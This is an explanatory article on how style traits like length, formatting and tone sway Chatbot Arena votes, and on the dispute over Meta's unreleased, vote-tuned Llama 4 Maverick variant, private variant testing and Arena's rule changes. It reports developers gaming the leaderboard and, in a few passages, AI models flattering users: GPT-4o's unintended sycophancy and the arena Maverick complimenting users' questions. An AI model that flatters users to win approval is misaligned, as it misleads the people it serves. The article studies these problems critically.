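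After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th on the leaderboard and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis was still observational. For example, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would attribute some of that improvement to length. The group hoped to run randomised trials, which would address this problem.

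### A tool that found no effect of length

VibeCheck, an earlier tool that uses language models to find style differences between models, gave a conflicting result. Findeis and colleagues ran both tools on the same 1,000 MultiPref comparisons, with the same expert votes and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They gave VibeCheck the ten traits for which Feedback Forensics had found the strongest associations.

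The two tools agreed on the direction of eight traits. Politeness scored 0.12 with both, and the use of examples scored 0.18 with Feedback Forensics and 0.22 with VibeCheck. But verbosity scored 0.23 with Feedback Forensics and zero with VibeCheck, and conciseness scored -0.25 with Feedback Forensics and 0.01 with VibeCheck. Factual correctness is one of the eight traits, although it scored 0.20 with Feedback Forensics and practically zero with VibeCheck.

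The tools used the same votes and judging model, so their disagreement must come from how they describe and score each trait. VibeCheck is probably wrong about length, because LMSYS found a clear association between length and winning votes by counting tokens, without an AI judge. There is no such simple check for factual correctness.

Findeis and colleagues also used VibeCheck and Inverse Constitutional AI to find traits without a preset list. The tools generated completeness, technical complexity and level of detail, none of which is on the list of 40 traits. Complete answers tend to be long, so a preference for completeness could explain part of the score for verbosity.

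### Tone and emojis after adjustment

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The weight was 0.029 for a very positive tone, 0.015 for positive, -0.026 for neutral and -0.043 for negative, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had a weight of -0.004, which is close to zero.

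Without any adjustment, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a fuller version of the post, concluded that voters generally prefer emotional expressiveness. The weights support a milder conclusion, since the weight for a very positive tone is about an eighth of the weight for length. The emoji result has two weaknesses, because emojis often come with a cheerful tone, which has its own term in the regression, and because a feature that few responses contain gets a small weight on this scale even if it affects votes when it appears. A regression that kept tone but left out length and formatting gave nearly the same emoji weight, -0.005.

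*HumT DumT* (2025) reports contrary evidence on tone. In several preference datasets, with hundreds of thousands of samples, the preferred responses were about 4 percent less human-like in tone on an automatic measure. They were also less warm and more socially distant. Because this compares averages, it may partly reflect other differences between preferred and rejected responses, such as length or formatting. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that warmer responses generally win.

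### Newer votes

The association with length and formatting has persisted beyond the models of 2024. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the style weights had been fairly stable over time. The leaderboard has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025, but this changes how the site counts votes, not what voters see.

The evidence from 2026 comes from sites other than Chatbot Arena. *RSI Arena* (2026), based on fewer than 2,000 votes, reports that people still preferred longer and more formatted answers. The largest study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), used a regression much like LMSYS's to analyse about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, a French government arena. It reconstructed each response as it stood when the user voted, so that later turns of the conversation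 could not affect the measurements.

A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 27 percent higher odds of winning when considered alone, 19 percent when the model included the other formatting features, and 11 percent when it also included length and language features. Length was associated with 8 percent higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 17 percent. Bold text was more strongly associated with winning than length was, the reverse of LMSYS's result. The studies scale their features differently and their voters use different languages, so the ranking of bold text and length is less certain than the finding that both tend to go with winning.

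Emojis were associated with 9 percent higher odds of winning when considered alone and about 3 percent higher odds after the full adjustment. The effect is small but, unlike the Arena results, statistically distinguishable from zero.

Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether removing the influence of style gives a better measure of capability. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better than the raw one. One would expect this if some of the length and formatting that voters reward makes answers more complete or easier to use. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

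## The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick and the case for leaderboard gaming

On 5 April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, which let anyone run the model. Meta's announcement also advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which placed it second. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", listed on the site as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta did not release. Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Nathan Lambert found the explanation in the announcement's wording and criticised Meta for holding back the model that earned the advertised score.

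LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with prompts, responses and votes. In a statement of 8 April, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena also promised to tighten its policy and to rank the released model. By 12 April that model ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which added that many score differences on the leaderboard were marginal.

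Meta described the experimental version as optimised for conversation. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said the uneven quality users reported was due to hosting services that had not yet stabilised their setups. He also denied that the company had trained on test sets. Hosting problems may explain some bad answers in the first week, but not the difference in rank, because LMArena had tested two different models.

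### How the two versions differ

Findeis and colleagues compared the arena and public versions of Llama 4 Maverick. They couldn't run the arena version, so they took its responses from the published battles and had the public version answer the same prompts. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each pair of responses.

| Stronger in the arena model | Strength | Weaker in the arena model | Strength |
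|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | More concise | -0.75 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 | More formal language | -0.37 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | Follows the requested format more strictly | -0.14 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 | More avoidant tone | -0.07 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | Acknowledges uncertainty more | -0.03 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 | Refuses to answer | -0.02 |
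| Friendlier | 0.92 | | |

Every pair contains one response from each model, so strength here is the share of pairs in which the annotator judged that the arena model showed the trait more, minus the share in which it judged that the public model did. The arena model therefore wrote the longer response in at least 97 percent of pairs and complimented the user more in at least 92 percent. Eight traits have a strength beyond 0.85 in either direction between the two Mavericks, whereas none did when Findeis and colleagues compared ten GPT, Claude and Gemini models with GPT-4o on other prompts.

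Findeis and colleagues list the ten highest and ten lowest trait strengths. Emoji use is in neither list, so its strength is between 0.01 and 0.83. The Decoder reported frequent emoticons in the published battles.

Nobody voted on these pairs, and Findeis and colleagues did not use the votes LMArena published, which came from battles between the arena model and other opponents. Their comparison therefore shows which traits the arena model exhibits, but not whether those traits won it votes. The traits also only partly match what voters favoured in the 2024 Arena data. Length and formatting were among the most encouraged traits there, but compliments and friendliness each had a strength of only 0.02, and personal pronouns scored -0.01. Either Meta had other evidence about what wins votes, or some of these traits came along with the ones it wanted.

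### The gaming argument

Reward hacking means raising a measured score in ways that do not serve what the score was meant to measure. The term usually describes a model in training, but a developer can do the same to a leaderboard. The case that this happens on Chatbot Arena has four premises:

1. Votes go with traits that are separable from the substance of a response.
2. A developer can change those traits at will.
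3. Changing them raises the model's score.
4. The higher score does not mean a more useful model.

### Separating style from substance

Length and formatting clearly go with winning votes, but partly, perhaps, because they often carry substance with them.

LMArena's style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the arena model from second place to fifth. The public model ranked 32nd, so length and formatting, at the weight they have for the average model, seem to explain only a small part of the gap. Tone, which style control ignored at the time, could explain the rest. But LMArena later estimated a much smaller weight for tone than for length, so the arena model may also have given better answers.

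### Changing traits on purpose

The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick are good evidence that a developer can greatly change a model's style. Meta had both versions ready at the same time, and their responses differed in length and enthusiasm on almost every prompt.

Developers can push a trait a long way, but they have less control over what else changes. When OpenAI tried to give its models a playful style, they also started mentioning goblins, and its changes to GPT-4o unintentionally made the model flatter users. Training a model to write longer answers might also lead it to explain its reasoning more fully, which would improve some of them.

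### Whether tuning raised Maverick's score

The fall from second place to 32nd suggests that Meta's customisation won Maverick many votes. A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in a passage Willison quotes, that it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". He added that the released version had no such tuning.

Zuckerberg was in a position to know, although the remark also gave him a flattering explanation for the public model's low rank. His remark supports the claim that tuning for the Arena works, but it doesn't show what the tuning changed. Comparing the two versions doesn't show this either, because they differ in at least eight traits and possibly in the quality of their content.

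### Private testing

Some of the arena model's score may also have been luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and academic colleagues, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard and another 16 on its vision leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to publish the results of variants they chose not to release.

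A measured score is a model's true score plus random error. A developer that tests several variants and publishes only the highest score will tend to pick one that is truly better at winning votes and whose random error was positive. The expected maximum of several noisy scores is higher than the expected value of any single variant's score, even if all the variants are identical.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated this effect but gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In its reply, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about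 64 percent of decisive votes, and a lead of 11 points to about 52 percent.

A rough calculation supports the lower figure. In mid-April 2025, a Gemini model with 3,325 votes had a confidence interval of about 12 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 6. The best of 50 equally good variants would on average score 2.2 standard errors too high, or about 13 points. With Meta's 27 variants, the excess would be about 12 points, or more if each had fewer votes. The fifth-highest score on the leaderboard at that time was 1392, so a model in 32nd place must have been more than 25 points below 1417, and probably far more, which means luck can't account for most of the gap between the two Mavericks.

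The Cohere group also tried the strategy on the real site. It submitted two identical copies of its Aya Vision 8B model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the 32B model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena answered that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is true, but a developer who submits several copies and chooses the highest score benefits from that noise.

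The more important disagreement is about variants that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defence, argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that any gain due to luck fades as new votes arrive. Willison replied that if companies can test dozens of models and publish only the winner, the site is encouraging them to game it. New votes would not correct the ranking of a variant that is reliably better at pleasing voters but no better otherwise. Whether that counts as gaming depends on the fourth premise.

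Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It cited the policy on unreleased models it had published in March 2024, and said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. By late May 2025 Arena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models, so private testing was routine. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private models from academic labs in the period it examined, and suggested that only some developers knew about the option.

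### Access to Arena data

Developers whose models appear on the site also receive prompts from its visitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7 percent and 41 fully open-source models 8.9 percent. Arena complained that the last figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share of open models at 40.9 percent. The paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6 percent, which is close to Arena's count. The disagreement is about whether the distribution is fair. Arena shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and large companies tend to have several of them.

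Old prompts are useful to a developer because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much the data could help, the Cohere group trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. It tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent. It also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

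| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge declined slightly. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on whether a developer can train for the Arena, but Arena objected that no people voted in it. The experiment used ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6 percent with those of the real site. That correlation among ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data, and in MultiPref an AI judge favoured length and formatting somewhat more than people did. The experiment also does not show whether the models learned a style that the judge rated highly or became better at the kinds of question Arena visitors ask, and MMLU would not detect either change.

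### Whether a higher score means a more useful model

The best defence of the votes is that presentation is part of what people want from a chatbot. Headings make a long answer easier to scan, and a friendly tone can make advice easier to take. LMArena argues that if testing on the site helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Results from the French arena Compar:IA fit this view, since removing the influence of style did not make the ranking a better measure of capability.

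Surge AI takes the opposite view. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one of its examples, a user asked Maverick for the time, and the response used bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't give the time. Surge sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial reason to criticise free votes from a crowd. Some disagreement is also normal, as it was among AlpacaEval's annotators.

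Capability tests suggest that Arena ranks can understate a model's capability as well as overstate it. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the public model 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time of release, and an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both results look better than its 32nd place in the Arena, although the lists cover different models. Outsiders could not run such tests on the arena model, so there is no public evidence on whether the tuning made it more or less capable.

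Another reason for doubt is that a vote records one person's reaction to one conversation. People may enjoy being praised for a good question at first but tire of it with repetition, and OpenAI concluded after the GPT-4o episode that it had given short-term feedback too much weight. Zuckerberg similarly said that benchmarks like the Arena are often skewed towards things that ordinary people don't do in Meta's products, and that Meta would be guided mainly by what its own users report and do. Meta's decision not to release the arena model is weak evidence that it didn't consider that model the better product, but developers who download open weights may want a plainer model than people chatting in an app do.

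So the fourth premise is plausible for Maverick but unproven. The complaint about Meta's advertising doesn't depend on it, because even if the arena model was excellent, anyone who downloaded Maverick because of the 1417 score got a different model.

### Arena's rules since Maverick

Arena's current policy, last updated on 30 April, addresses that complaint by requiring a developer to confirm in writing that the model it tests before launch is identical to the one it intends to release (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, or if the model is not publicly available within two weeks of the score's release, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can evaluate it again. The developer must also give Arena access for at least 30 days, and Arena treats a score from before the launch as preliminary. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also mentions a public commitment,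 such as a blog post, that the model will become generally available.

Arena was less willing to restrict private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had asked it to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in 2025, instead allows all developers to test multiple variants, within the system's constraints. In its reply, Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after launch. It accepted the request for a public list of retired models.

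These rules would have prevented Meta from advertising the score of a model it didn't release, but a developer could still tune a model to win votes and then release it.

### Whether developers follow the votes

If the Arena strongly shaped how developers train their models, newer models' responses should have become longer and more heavily formatted. Findeis and colleagues compared ten models with GPT-4o and found no such general trend. The table gives the trait strengths for seven of them, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the annotator. Positive values mean the model shows the trait more than GPT-4o does.

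| Model | More verbose | More structured formatting | More bold and italics | Compliments the user | Ends with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | -0.85 | -0.63 | -0.50 | -0.10 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | -0.58 | -0.47 | -0.43 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -0.26 | -0.21 | -0.42 | -0.07 | -0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.34 | -0.01 | 0.23 |
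| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | -0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.03 | -0.10 |

OpenAI's models moved sharply away from what the votes reward. GPT-5-Chat wrote longer and more formatted answers than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1-Chat wrote much shorter and plainer ones, and GPT-5.3-Chat only partly reversed that change. Google's models kept writing long, heavily formatted answers. Anthropic's models began to use more formatting, and their answers ended up close to GPT-4o's in length. The labels from Claude Haiku 4.5 show the same broad pattern for length and formatting.

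Averaged over all 40 traits, the largest difference between any two models in a family was 0.26 for the three newer GPT models and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. The GPT models therefore changed the most, even though OpenAI released them over a shorter period.

Compliments almost disappeared from the Gemini models after 2.5 Pro and from GPT-5.1-Chat. Voters had never rewarded compliments much. Responses that ended with a question tended to lose in the 2024 Arena data, yet GPT-5-Chat and Claude Opus 4.7 asked closing questions more often than GPT-4o.

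This evidence doesn't show why the companies made these changes. Long answers cost more to generate, and users of a company's own app may want something different from Arena visitors. LMArena had also reduced the reward for length and formatting by making style-controlled scores the default in May 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. Google's models may give long answers because length wins votes, or because Google thinks thorough answers are better. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro led the leaderboard in April 2025 both with and without style control, so its lead did not depend on length and formatting alone.
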